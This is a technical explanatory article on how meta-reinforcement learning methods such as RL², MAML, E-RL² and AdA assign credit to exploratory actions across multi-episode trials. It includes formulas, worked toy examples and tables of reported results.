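# Credit assignment for exploration in meta-reinforcement learning

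## How multi-episode trials are set up and how training assigns credit across them

Meta-reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent practises on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one within a few attempts. It addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which has produced programs that play Atari games and Go but needs an enormous amount of practice. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) reported in *RL²* that an Atari agent of the time needed nearly 40 days of nonstop play for one game, compared with two hours for a human player.

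A person who meets a new game spends part of those two hours finding out how it works, and an agent that learns fast has to explore in a similar way. Exploring usually lowers reward while it lasts and raises it later, often in a later attempt, but training frequently fails to credit the exploration for the later reward. Researchers disagree about why, but their explanations all assume the same arrangement of tasks, attempts and rewards.

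### Reinforcement learning in brief

An agent acts in steps. At step $t$ it observes a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a number $r_t$ called the reward, and finds itself in a new state. Its policy, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, is the rule that gives each action a probability; here a neural network with weights $\theta$ computes it. One attempt at a task, from a start state to an end, is an episode. The return of an action is the sum of the rewards that follow it, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count less:

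$$g_t = \sum_{l=t}^{T-1} \gamma^{\,l-t}\, r_l$$

Policy-gradient methods let the agent act for a while and then shift the weights so that actions with good returns become more probable. The direction of the shift is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\, A_t\Big]$$

where $A_t$, the advantage, measures how far the return of $a_t$ exceeded a baseline, which is an estimate of the return to be expected anyway. A negative advantage makes the action rarer.

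Credit assignment means deciding how strongly to reinforce each earlier action for a later reward, and in this formula $A_t$ alone determines that strength. An action gets credit for any reward included in its return, whether or not it caused that reward. Only averaging over many episodes separates the actions that helped from those that happened to come before high rewards.

### The outer loop and the inner algorithm

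*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a function that maps the data gathered so far to a policy, and meta-reinforcement learning as learning all or part of that function. A slow training process, the outer loop, changes the network's weights over many tasks. The inner algorithm is the procedure the trained agent uses to adapt to a new task.

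Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018) use the example of a robot cook in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*. Kitchens differ in layout, and the pots may be in any cupboard. Training the robot from scratch in a customer's home would take too long and might be dangerous, so the maker trains it on many kitchens in advance, until it has a good procedure for finding its way around one it has never entered. This requires more training data, and the procedure may fail in a kitchen unlike any in the training set. The hoped-for gain is much faster learning. As a yardstick, they suggest that an ideal meta-learner should need fewer than ten episodes where policy gradients need over 100,000 samples.

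A task in this setting is an environment with its own rewards and dynamics. The outer loop draws a task at random, and the agent attempts it for several episodes. These episodes make up a trial, and the agent keeps its memory between episodes until the trial ends.

Because the agent does not know which task it has drawn, a trial is formally one long episode of a larger problem in which the task's identity is hidden. Every action both earns reward and provides evidence about the task. Duan and colleagues trace the idea to the dual control theory of the 1960s, in which a controller has to steer a system and learn about it at once. The optimal solution, called the Bayes-optimal policy, has the highest expected reward over the trial given the distribution of tasks. It explores exactly as long as the expected gain in later reward outweighs the reward given up by exploring. Computing this policy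 directly is infeasible except in very simple cases, so training aims to approximate it.

### RL², step by step

The most direct attempt is RL², short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". It uses a recurrent neural network, which has a hidden state, a vector of activations that the network updates at every step and carries forward to the next. In one experiment by Duan and colleagues, the agent has to find a target in a small maze using only camera images. It gets +1 for reaching the target, −0.04 for every step and −0.001 for bumping into a wall.

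1. The training program picks one of 1,000 combinations of maze layout and target position, and sets the hidden state to a blank value.
2. At each step the network receives the current image, its own previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag that equals 1 if an episode has just ended. It updates its hidden state and puts out a probability for each action.
3. When the agent reaches the target, or after 250 steps, the episode ends. The program starts another in the same maze with the same target. The hidden state carries over.
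4. After two episodes the trial is over. The program discards the hidden state and picks the next maze.
5. Once it has collected a batch of trials, the outer loop works out the returns, with each trial treated as one continuous sequence, and updates the weights by a policy-gradient method.

The weights do not change within a trial, so if the agent wanders in the first episode and walks straight to the target in the second, the difference must come from the hidden state. The hidden state therefore holds what the agent has learned about this maze, and the weights hold the procedure for learning it. This is why the network takes unusual inputs. It needs the actions and rewards to work out which actions lead to reward, and the flag marks when the agent jumped back to a start state for reasons unrelated to its last move.

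Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, independently developed the same method and found that their agent fell to chance level on simple choice problems when they withheld the reward input. Their terms differ confusingly, with "episode" meaning the whole period on one task and "trial" meaning a single round within it. After training, they froze the weights and tested on new tasks, so any learning had to happen in the hidden state. Both teams reported performance near that of hand-designed algorithms on small problems.

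*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) applies the same structure to a language model, whose memory is the text in its context rather than a hidden state. After each failed episode, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the next episode begins with the earlier attempts and reflections in context. A trial ends at the first success or after three episodes.

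None of these procedures includes a reward term for exploration itself. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the pressure to explore implicit, because an agent that has to do well over several episodes does better if it finds out early what kind of task it is in.

### Adaptation by a gradient step

The other large family of methods keeps a conventional learning rule inside the trial and trains only its starting point. Its model is MAML, from Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. The agent runs a few episodes of task $i$ with the initial weights $\theta$, and then takes an ordinary policy-gradient step on them:

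$$\theta_i' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta \hat{J}_i(\theta)$$

Here $\hat{J}_i$ is the return estimated from those episodes and $\alpha$ is a step size. The agent then runs new episodes of the same task with the adapted weights $\theta_i'$. The outer loop updates $\theta$ to increase the return from these later episodes, which requires differentiating through the gradient step that produced $\theta_i'$.

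MAML changes the weights within the trial using a general-purpose algorithm, so it may keep improving on a task unlike those in training, where an RL² network has no such algorithm to use. However, MAML can adapt only after it has collected complete episodes, while an RL² agent can change its behavior during an episode. MAML also leaves open how much credit the early episodes should get for the update they made possible. Stadie and colleagues argue that the usual calculation omits part of this credit.

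### Which episodes count

Should reward in the exploration episodes count at all? It depends on the use. A robot that has an afternoon to look around before the owner comes home can afford to earn nothing in that time, and a player in a tournament cannot. The survey by Beck and colleagues covers both cases with one formula. Number the $N$ episodes of a trial from 0, and write $g_0^{(n)}$ for the return of episode $n$ counted from its first step. The objective is

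$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n=K}^{N-1} g_0^{(n)}\Big]$$

with the average taken over tasks and over the chance events in a trial. $K$ is the number of free exploration episodes at the start. With $K=0$ every episode counts, and this is the cumulative-reward objective. With $K$ of 1 or more, training is for the reward of the episodes that follow exploration, and this is the final-episode objective.

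RL² uses the cumulative-reward objective. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (Norman and Clune, 2023) classifies VariBAD, which adds an explicit estimate of the current task, and HyperX, which adds a temporary bonus for visiting novel states, under the same objective. It classifies DREAM and MetaCURE, which train exploration separately from exploitation, under the final-episode objective. DREAM's setup is typical of methods with this objective. Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices*, give the agent one exploration episode, ignore its reward, and sum the returns over the exploitation episodes that follow. MAML also belongs in this group, since in its simplest form the agent uses one episode for the update and the outer loop scores only the next ($K=1$, $N=2$). E-RL² switches RL² to the final-episode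 objective by setting the rewards of exploration episodes to zero when it computes returns.

The choice of objective can change which behaviour is best. In an invented task, a known source of reward is worth 6 an episode, and a hidden one, which takes a whole episode to find, is worth 10. Over three episodes, an agent that sticks to the known source earns 6, 6 and 6, while one that searches first earns 0, 10 and 10. The searcher wins by 20 to 18 under the cumulative-reward objective, and by 20 to 12 if reward from the first episode is not counted. Discounting later rewards can reverse the narrower result, making the known source the better choice under the cumulative-reward objective.

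### The return of a first-episode action

For an action in the first episode to get credit for reward in the second, its return has to reach across the boundary between them. Jiang and colleagues write this return in two parts. For the action at step $t$ of episode $n$,

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

The term $g_t^{(n)}$ is the within-episode part, the discounted reward still to come in the current episode. The sum is the cross-episode part, which adds the return of each later episode, multiplied by the cross-episode discount $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ once for every episode boundary in between. Ordinary reinforcement learning has only the within-episode part, so it would give no credit to an action that uncovered valuable information but led to no reward in the current episode.

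In this version the first and last actions of an episode receive the same cross-episode credit, because the discount counts episodes and ignores steps. RL² in its original form has only one discount, $\gamma$, which applies at every step of the trial. If each episode lasts $T$ steps, the return of a later episode $m$ then enters with the factor

$$\gamma^{\,(m-n)T-t}$$

For the opening action of an episode, where $t=0$, reward one episode later is discounted by a factor of $\gamma^T$. With episodes of 100 steps, even a discount of 0.99 gives a factor of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$ for reward one episode later and $0.99^{500} \approx 0.007$ for reward five episodes later.

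| Discount and episode length | 1 episode later | 2 episodes later | 5 episodes later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 per step, 10 steps | 0.904 | 0.818 | 0.605 |
| 0.99 per step, 100 steps | 0.366 | 0.134 | 0.007 |
| 0.99 per step, 250 steps | 0.081 | 0.007 | under 0.00001 |
| 0.999 per step, 100 steps | 0.905 | 0.819 | 0.606 |
| 0.6 per episode, any length | 0.600 | 0.360 | 0.078 |

Duan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 in all their experiments. In the mazes, if an agent wanders until the 250-step limit, its first moves get only about 8% credit for a reward at the start of the second episode. The trained agent found the target in 52 steps on average, which raises the credit to 59%. Less credit therefore carries over between episodes early in training, when the agent is slow and has the most to learn. The last row of the table shows the default of Jiang and colleagues, who use a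 separate discount at episode boundaries so that the credit lost there doesn't depend on episode length.

In the invented task above, a cross-episode discount of 0.6 reverses the ranking: the agent that never searches scores 11.8 and the searcher 9.6. Searching scores higher only if the discount is above roughly 0.82 per episode, or about 0.998 per step for 100-step episodes. At a discount of 0.6, even an outer loop that optimised the discounted score perfectly would produce an agent that does not explore, because not searching scores higher.

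Discounting is still used mostly because it reduces noise. Without it, the return of the first action includes the randomness of every later step in the trial, and the outer loop needs many more trials to isolate that action's effect. Generalized advantage estimation, which Duan and colleagues also used, reduces noise too, but it shortens the reach of credit in a less visible way. A reward $k$ steps away enters the advantage directly only with weight $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, where $\lambda$ is a parameter of the method, and the baseline's prediction replaces the rest. For small randomly generated tasks with episodes of 10 steps, they set $\lambda$ to 0.3, which gives a reward one episode later a direct weight of about 0.000005. Practically all credit across the episode boundary therefore has to pass through the baseline, which must first learn to predict higher returns for an agent that has good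 information than for one that doesn't.

*MAGE* (2026), a later method for language-model agents, takes over the two-part return but changes what counts as reward. An episode earns its improvement over the one before, $R(\tau_n) - R(\tau_{n-1})$, where $R(\tau_n)$ is the task reward of episode $n$. With no discount these differences cancel in a chain. The improvements from episode $n$ onwards add up to the last episode's reward minus that of episode $n-1$, and the second quantity is already settled when the agent acts. A sum over all episodes has turned into a final-episode objective. (With a discount below 1 the earlier episodes keep some weight. The formula as printed also nests the full return of each later episode inside the sum, where Jiang and colleagues have only the within-episode part, and taken literally it counts distant improvements more than once.)

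A recurrent agent has to learn both what to do in the first episode and what to remember from it in the next. Liu and colleagues describe end-to-end training, in which the agent learns exploration and exploitation together from task reward alone, as passing the returns of exploitation back through the recurrent policy. This works quite directly for memory, since the hidden state in the second episode is a differentiable function of the inputs in the first, and gradients can therefore adjust how the network stores them. Gradients can't reach actions the same way, because the agent samples each action at random from its policy. An exploratory action gets credit only through the cross-episode part of its return, a single noisy number that it shares with every other action of the episode.

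This matters less in the mazes of Duan and colleagues, because searching for the target is also how the agent earns the first episode's reward, so the within-episode part already encourages search. In the task with the hidden source, the within-episode part discourages search, because searching reduces reward by 6 immediately. The gain comes an episode later, discounted, and only if the agent by then knows how to use what it found.

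## The view that reward over the whole trial is enough

One view is that the task with the hidden source needs no special remedy. If searching increases total reward over the trial, an outer loop that keeps raising total reward should eventually produce an agent that searches. On this view, end-to-end training on cumulative reward is already the right method, and an agent that doesn't explore has either had too little training or faces a task where exploring doesn't increase total reward.

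### Why the optimal policy needs no exploration bonus

Write $h$ for everything the agent has seen so far in the trial. The most reward it can still expect is

$$V^*(h) = \max_a \, \mathbb{E}\big[\, r + V^*(h') \mid h, a \,\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward for action $a$ and $h'$ is the history once the agent has seen the result. The expectation covers every task that is still possible given $h$. If the action reveals something useful, the agent can choose better from $h'$ onwards, so $V^*(h')$ is higher on average. The formula therefore already includes the value of information, in the same units as reward and for exactly as many steps as the trial has left.

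A bonus for exploring would count that value twice. If the trial in the hidden-source task is cut to two episodes, staying with the known source earns 12 (6 + 6) and searching earns 10 (0 + 10). A bonus of 3 for searching raises its total to 13, so the agent searches and loses 2 units of real reward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* describes a need to explore "as fast as possible", which is slightly too strong, since the best policy in this two-episode task doesn't explore at all.

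Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a task in which the agent must give up immediate reward to get information. The task is a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and receives that arm's reward. The agent gets five pulls per trial. One of ten arms, chosen at random for each trial, gives a reward of 5, and the other nine give 1. An eleventh arm gives at most 1, but its reward identifies the arm that gives 5 (a reward of 0.2 means arm 2).

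The informative arm has the lowest expected reward on the first pull, 0.55 against 1.4 for any other arm, but pulling it first gives the highest expected total over five pulls. An agent that reads the number and then takes the prize four times earns 20.55 on average, while one that tries the ten other arms in turn until it hits the prize earns 11. The trained agent pulled the informative arm once and then took the prize every time. Thompson sampling is a standard method that draws a guess about the task from current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true. It searched only the other arms, because the informative arm is not the best one to pull under any guess.

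This is good evidence for the view, because the agent had to give up reward to explore. The test was mild, though, since the agent gave up 0.85 and could recover it on the next pull. Wang and colleagues also helped training along by including an entropy term in the loss, which favours random choices. They reduced its weight from 1 to 0 over the course of training, so it doesn't affect the final objective. While the term lasts, however, the agent keeps pulling every arm, including the informative one, and can learn what the number means.

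The formula describes the best policy, but the outer loop can't compare all policies. It starts from a random network and adjusts it using whatever trials that network produces. To reinforce an exploratory action, it needs trials in which the agent took that action and then used the result. The outer loop therefore has to explore possible behaviours during training, which is separate from the trained agent's exploration of a new task. The optimality argument shows that the trained agent's exploration needs no incentive of its own, but it doesn't cover exploration by the outer loop.

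### Bandits and mazes in 2016

Duan and colleagues compared RL² with hand-designed algorithms on bandits whose arms give a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The strongest reference was the Gittins index, a classical method that is Bayes-optimal when rewards are discounted and the pulls never end. Another was a greedy method, which always pulls the arm with the best estimated success rate. The figures below are total rewards, averaged over 1,000 bandits per row.

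| Pulls | Arms | Random | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 5 | 49.9 | 74.8 | 74.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 49.8 | 78.0 | 64.5 | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| 500 | 5 | 249.8 | 380.6 | 402.0 | 405.8 | 401.6 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² did as well as the Gittins index on short problems but fell behind on the longest, where it achieved 88% of the index's gain over random play. To test whether the network was too weak to represent a better strategy, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins method, and it then performed as well as the method itself. The network could therefore represent a better strategy, but the outer loop had failed to find it. The discount of 0.99 may have contributed, since it gives the first pulls almost no credit for reward near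 the end of a 500-pull trial.

The same pattern appeared on small random tasks with ten states and five actions. With 10 episodes per trial, RL² scored 156 against 150 for the best hand-designed method, but with 100 episodes it scored 1,914 against 1,974. Duan and colleagues concluded that the outer loop's problem gets harder as trials get longer. This is a difficulty for the view that reward over the whole trial is enough, because exploration is most useful in long trials.

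End-to-end training also adapts exploration to the kind of task the agent will meet. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, the success probabilities of two arms always added up to 1, so pulling either arm gave information about both. Agents trained on such pairs came close to the Gittins index and beat an agent trained on independent arms, but they did worse than that agent when tested on independent arms. A fixed exploration rule couldn't have adapted this way, but how well the adaptation works depends on how closely the test tasks match the training tasks.

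The maze results show memory more clearly than a willingness to explore. In small mazes, Duan and colleagues' agent took an average of 52 steps to find the target in the first episode and 39 in the second. In mazes larger than any in its training, the averages were 180 and 152. The second attempt took longer than the first in 8% of the small mazes and 29% of the large ones, and sometimes the agent forgot where the target was and searched again. Wang and colleagues describe a similar navigation study, in which an agent took about 100 steps to find a hidden goal for the first time and about 30 on later visits. In both cases the agent had to search anyway to earn its first reward.

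### AdA, the same approach at scale

In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), Bauer, Baumli and colleagues at DeepMind applied the approach to a far larger problem. Their agent, AdA, acts in simulated 3D worlds with more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks. It receives camera images and earns reward for every frame in which it satisfies a goal, such as holding a black cube. The world often contains no such cube at the start. Rules, some of them hidden from the agent, determine what objects turn into when brought together, and some combinations destroy objects the agent needs.

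Each training trial had one to six episodes of 10 to 40 seconds, and the agent received the number remaining as input. (The paper swaps the terms "trial" and "episode".) The outer loop maximised discounted reward over the whole trial, with no bonus for exploring. On over 80% of 1,000 new tasks, AdA's score in the last episode rose with the number of episodes. It typically tried combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. On 30 hand-made tasks, it improved from one episode to the next about as quickly as 100 human players did.

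Bauer and colleagues raised the maximum length of training trials from 6 to 24 episodes and found that agents improved further in later episodes, even with their memory unchanged. They attribute this to better strategies for exploring and refining. The result fits the optimality argument well, since information is more valuable in a longer trial.

It is still unclear whether AdA ever gives up reward to learn something. Norman and Clune write that, according to its makers, the agent "always maximized current episode return", but Bauer and colleagues, who made it, report a narrower finding. Across the test set, AdA's first-episode score was almost the same in one-episode trials as in eight-episode trials. An agent that gave up early reward for information should have scored lower in the first episode of the longer trials. Bauer and colleagues conclude that the number of episodes doesn't change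 AdA's behaviour in any way that affects its score.

They offer two explanations. This may be the best policy for these tasks, or it may reflect a limitation of the training, which counted reward from all episodes but discounted later ones, and so may have encouraged short-sighted behaviour. The first is plausible because many of the tasks resemble the mazes, in that an agent that doesn't know the rules has to experiment to earn anything, even in a single episode. The comparison is also weakened by its use of eight episodes, more than AdA had ever had in training. But another result also suggests that AdA gives up little or no reward in its first episode. In single-episode trials, it scored as well as an agent trained only on such trials, which had no later episodes to explore for. The results don't show that AdA earns the maximum in its first episode, or what it would do where a sacrifice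 was clearly worthwhile.

### A language model trained without an exploration incentive

The most explicit defence of the view is *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025). It proposed that an agent trained only to maximise reward will explore if three conditions hold: tasks recur, so that early information stays useful; the agent has a memory that spans episodes; and training credits early actions with later reward. Rentschler and Roberts then removed each condition in turn.

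Their agent is Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with about three billion weights, which they fine-tuned by Q-learning. In Q-learning the network has no separate policy. It estimates the value $Q(h,a)$ of each action given the history in its context, and training moves the estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(h', a')$$

After training, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. A separate cross-episode discount, normally 0.9, replaces $\gamma$ at episode boundaries. After each episode the program draws a new task with probability $1/n$, so trials vary in length and last $n$ episodes on average.

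One test problem was a bandit with three arms and one pull per episode. The other was Frozen Lake, a small grid with holes and a goal, where reaching the goal in $t$ steps gives a reward of $1/t$. The scores below are scaled so that random play gets 0 and an agent that knows the task gets 1.

| Mean episodes per task | Bandit, Thompson sampling | Bandit, trained agent | Frozen Lake, trained agent |
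|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.614 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.339 | 0.509 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.092 | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 | −0.066 | 0.043 | −0.050 |

Rentschler and Roberts take the decline as confirmation that exploration needs recurring tasks. The table supports this only weakly, because they measured exploration by total reward. When the bandit changes after every pull, past pulls are useless and no agent can beat chance. Thompson sampling, which explores by design, falls just as steeply. The scores show that information loses its value for any agent when tasks don't recur. Telling whether their agent explored less would require looking at its choices.

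As expected, scores were lower when the memory was too short. In the bandit, the score was 0.547 with a context of 64 tokens and about zero with 32. Frozen Lake needs a longer memory because its episodes are longer, and its score fell from 0.670 with 1,024 tokens to 0.120 with 256. More memory didn't always help, however. The bandit score was higher with 256 tokens (0.792) than with 1,024 (0.704).

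In the third condition, Rentschler and Roberts set the cross-episode discount to zero, so an action got no credit for anything after its episode ended. In the bandit, where an episode is one pull, the network then learns to predict only the immediate reward of each arm. They report no appreciable loss of performance there but give no figure. In Frozen Lake, the score fell from 0.670 (95% interval ±0.074) to 0.408 (±0.089). Credit from later episodes therefore clearly helped in Frozen Lake, although the network kept about three-fifths of its gain over random play without it.

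### Pseudo-Thompson sampling

Rentschler and Roberts suggest that an agent that values only the next reward tries different arms by accident. A network trained to predict reward should output each arm's average, and always choosing the highest average is purely greedy. But the output of a transformer, the type of network behind Llama, may vary erratically with small details of a long context. When there is little evidence about the arms, this variation could change which arm looks best, much as if each arm's value had been sampled from a distribution of plausible values. As evidence accumulates, the variation would matter less and the choices would become more consistent. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling and acknowledge that it has no theoretical proof.

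The evidence comes from running the agent repeatedly on the same bandit, each time with different randomly generated episodes already in its context. Its choices differed widely between runs at first and converged later. But a purely greedy agent could show the same pattern. If arm A succeeded in one context and failed in another, greedy agents given those contexts will choose differently at first and come to agree as they learn. A sharper test would be to calculate which arm has the highest expected reward given each context, and count how often the agent picks a different one.

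Another, simpler explanation is that small bandits hardly require deliberate exploration. In Duan and colleagues' results, the greedy method matched Thompson sampling with five arms and 100 pulls, and beat it with 10 pulls. Their greedy method initially assumes a success rate of one half for every arm. If an arm fails on its first pull, its estimate drops to one third, so the method moves on to an arm it hasn't tried. Rentschler and Roberts used three arms and about 30 pulls, and their baselines included a greedy method with added random choices but no purely greedy one. If a purely greedy method does about as well as Rentschler and Roberts's agent, the bandit result provides little evidence about credit assignment, and Frozen Lake is the more informative test.

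### What the random training data leaves untested

A more serious difficulty is that the agent never collected its own training data. Rentschler and Roberts generated the data in advance by choosing actions uniformly at random. In a three-armed bandit, random choices sample every arm many times. In a small grid, random moves visit most squares and sometimes reach the goal. The agent therefore saw informative actions and their consequences from the start, whatever value it assigned to them.

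Q-learning suits such random data. Its target uses the value of the best available next action, not the action taken in the data, so in principle it can learn the value of exploring and then exploiting even if no sequence in the data follows that strategy throughout. Random data also prevent a failure that can affect an RL² agent, which gathers its own data. If the agent stops exploring early in training, it also stops producing the trials that could show that exploring increases reward.

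In testing, Rentschler and Roberts also filled the agent's context with random episodes before its first decision. They don't say whether these episodes came from the task being tested. If they did, the agent started with information about the task that it hadn't explored to get. If they came from other tasks, the agent still had to explore to find out which task it faced, though it hadn't needed to explore in training.

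The state-visit counts for one Frozen Lake map suggest that the agent did some searching at test time. Over ten runs, it spent about 9% of its steps in holes during the first three episodes and 0.2% after the seventh, and it began to reach the goal only in the later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts also mention runs in which the agent kept walking into walls or never found the goal, and others in which it found the goal early by chance and then stopped exploring.

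The experiments therefore support the view that maximising reward is enough to produce an agent that gathers and uses information, provided the data cover the useful behaviours. They don't test whether an agent can discover those behaviours through its own trial and error, which is the point other researchers dispute.

### Delay and noise in long trials

Even with a perfect objective, the outer loop has to estimate from noisy samples how much an early action contributed. A rough calculation shows when this is hard. Suppose the outer loop has a budget of $M$ episodes, divided into trials of $N$ episodes each. The return of a single episode varies from chance with standard deviation $\sigma$, independently of the others, and an exploratory action in the first episode raises the return of each later one by $g$. Without discounting, the action's total benefit is $(N-1)g$. The noise in one trial's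 return is $\sigma\sqrt{N}$, and averaging over $M/N$ trials reduces it to $N\sigma/\sqrt{M}$. The ratio of benefit to noise is then

$$\frac{(N-1)\,g}{N\sigma/\sqrt{M}} \approx \frac{g\sqrt{M}}{\sigma}$$

The ratio barely depends on trial length, because longer trials add noise but also add episodes in which the information is useful. If the information helps in only one later episode, the ratio is smaller by a factor of about $N$, and the rest of the trial adds only noise.

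The most important quantity, $g$, depends on the agent. An untrained agent can't use what it finds, so its $g$ is close to zero, however valuable the information would be to a competent agent. The outer loop's signal is therefore weakest at the start of training, when it is needed to determine whether exploring is worthwhile.

Recurrent networks have a further problem with delay. To teach a network what to store in memory, training must trace the effect of a stored value backwards through every later step, which takes a lot of computation and memory. In practice, training traces back only a fixed number of steps, which is called truncated backpropagation. Wang and colleagues used a window of 100 steps for a task in which a trial could last 3,600. The agent saw two unfamiliar images, chose one by turning towards it, and had up to ten rounds to learn which image was rewarded and use that knowledge.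 A skilled agent needs 20 to 30 steps per round, so the window covers several rounds. An agent early in training can be much slower, so more than 100 steps can pass between a choice and the moment when remembering it would help.

Their results on this task also show that the outer loop can be unreliable. With the best settings, 43% of training runs reached top performance with a two-layer recurrent network, and 26% with a single layer. The other runs had the same objective and tasks, and differed only in their random starting conditions. Duan and colleagues also found that maze performance varied greatly with the initial weights, and they based their reported results on the best run.

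### Remedies that keep the single objective

Those who hold that trial reward is enough can treat all of this as an engineering problem, and several remedies leave the objective unchanged. AdA used three of them, including attention and automatic task selection. Instead of a purely recurrent network, it used one with attention, which lets the network look up stored records of earlier steps directly. A standard recurrent network failed to adapt in these worlds, and adding attention to it closed most of the gap with AdA's network. AdA also trained on tasks that a program selected as neither too easy nor too hard, which worked much better than drawing tasks at random.

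The third remedy was distillation, in which a new network starts by imitating one that is already trained. Bauer and colleagues found that a network with 265 million weights in its transformer did poorly when trained from scratch, but clearly outperformed the small design when it began by imitating a smaller trained agent. So at this scale the reward objective alone didn't produce the best agent. The large network first needed an example of competent behaviour, which the outer loop had found more easily in a smaller network.

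Another approach is to learn the agent's beliefs about the task separately from its policy. In *VariBAD* (2019), Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues trained one part of the system to estimate from the history which task the agent is in and how uncertain that estimate is. The policy takes this belief as an input and still maximises reward over the trial. In a small grid with an unknown goal, their agent came close to the Bayes-optimal policy, and from the third episode it did as well as an agent that knows where the goal is. In simulated robot tasks, it also earned more reward while adapting than earlier methods did.

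A learned belief addresses the memory problem, because the agent no longer has to learn what to remember from delayed reward alone. It also makes $g$ larger, since an agent with a good belief can use new information sooner. The exploratory action still gets its credit through the return, as in RL².

HyperX deals with rewards that are too rare for the outer loop to find. Norman and Clune describe its novelty bonus as starting high and falling gradually to zero during training. While the bonus lasts, the agent produces varied trials from which the outer loop can learn. After that, only task reward remains, so the bonus can't leave the agent exploring more than that reward justifies. The entropy term of Wang and colleagues has a similar role. A bonus that falls to zero works only if the agent has learned to use exploration to get more reward by the time the bonus ends. Norman and Clune found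 that RL², VariBAD and HyperX all did badly on some tasks where early exploration reduces reward.

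## The view that early episodes receive the wrong credit: E-MAML and E-RL²

Longer training, better memory and temporary bonuses don't change how credit is calculated. Stadie and colleagues argued that the calculation is wrong. An agent adapts using the data from its first episodes, so the outer loop should reinforce those episodes according to how well the agent performs after adapting. In their view, neither MAML nor RL² did this properly, and they proposed a different kind of fix for each. E-MAML adds a missing term to MAML's gradient, while E-RL² changes RL²'s objective.

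### The missing term in MAML

Let $\bar\tau$ stand for the early episodes and $\tau$ for an episode after the update. The adapted weights are $\theta' = U(\theta, \bar\tau)$, where $U$ is the gradient step. The quantity to maximise is the return of $\tau$, averaged over everything that can happen before and after the update:

$$J(\theta) = \iint R(\tau)\; \pi_{\theta'}(\tau)\; \pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\; d\bar\tau\, d\tau$$

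Here $\pi_\theta(\bar\tau)$ is the probability that the initial policy produces those early episodes, and $\pi_{\theta'}(\tau)$ is the probability that the adapted policy produces the later one. The initial weights $\theta$ enter twice. They are the starting point of the update, and they also determine which early episodes the agent collects. The product rule therefore gives two terms. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the outer loop can estimate both from samples:

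$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\theta'}(\tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\bar\tau)\big]$$

The first term moves the starting point so that an update on the same data produces a better policy. Stadie and colleagues identify this term with MAML. The second term makes early episodes more probable if the agent did well after updating on them.

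The early episodes' own rewards don't appear in the second term. Suppose episode A earned nothing, but the agent scored 10 after updating on it. Episode B earned 5, but the agent scored 6 afterwards. With a baseline of 8, the second term gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of −2, so it reinforces A and discourages B.

Stadie and colleagues expected this to free the early policy to explore, hence the E in the name, but they concede that "the validity of this interpretation remains an open question". Their caution seems right, because the term favours whatever early behaviour leads to a good update. A policy-gradient step often learns most from episodes that already earned high reward, and in tasks where this happens, the term would favour earning reward early.

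### E-RL² in a two-episode trial

For RL², Stadie and colleagues split each trial into exploration episodes followed by exploitation episodes. On the forward pass, when the network runs through the trial, it still receives every reward as an input. On the backward pass, when the outer loop computes returns for the weight update, it counts rewards from exploration episodes as zero:

$$G_t = \sum_{l \ge t} \gamma^{\,l-t}\, r_l\, \chi_l$$

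The mask $\chi_l$ is 0 in exploration episodes and 1 in exploitation episodes.

The task with the hidden source illustrates the effect (the reward per episode is 6 for staying and 10 once the agent has found the other source). In a trial of two episodes with no discounting, if the agent currently stays with the known source half the time and searches the other half, the baseline is 11 under RL² and 8 under E-RL².

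| First-episode behaviour | Stay | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards the network receives | 6, then 6 | 0, then 10 |
| Return under RL² | 12 | 10 |
| Advantage under RL² | +1 | −1 |
| Return under E-RL² | 6 | 10 |
| Advantage under E-RL² | −2 | +2 |

Searching has a return of 10 under both methods, so RL² does count the later reward. Only the return for staying changes, because E-RL² excludes the 6 earned in the first episode. RL² discourages searching here because searching earns less over the whole trial, and E-RL² encourages it because that 6 no longer counts.

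E-MAML makes a different kind of correction. It keeps MAML's objective, which never counted early reward, and adds a missing part of the gradient. Stadie and colleagues call E-RL² a "less principled" extension. NeurIPS published their work under a different title, *The Importance of Sampling in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2018). One NeurIPS reviewer observed that if they stated their objective explicitly, including the exploration episodes, then RL² trained on it would simply be E-RL².

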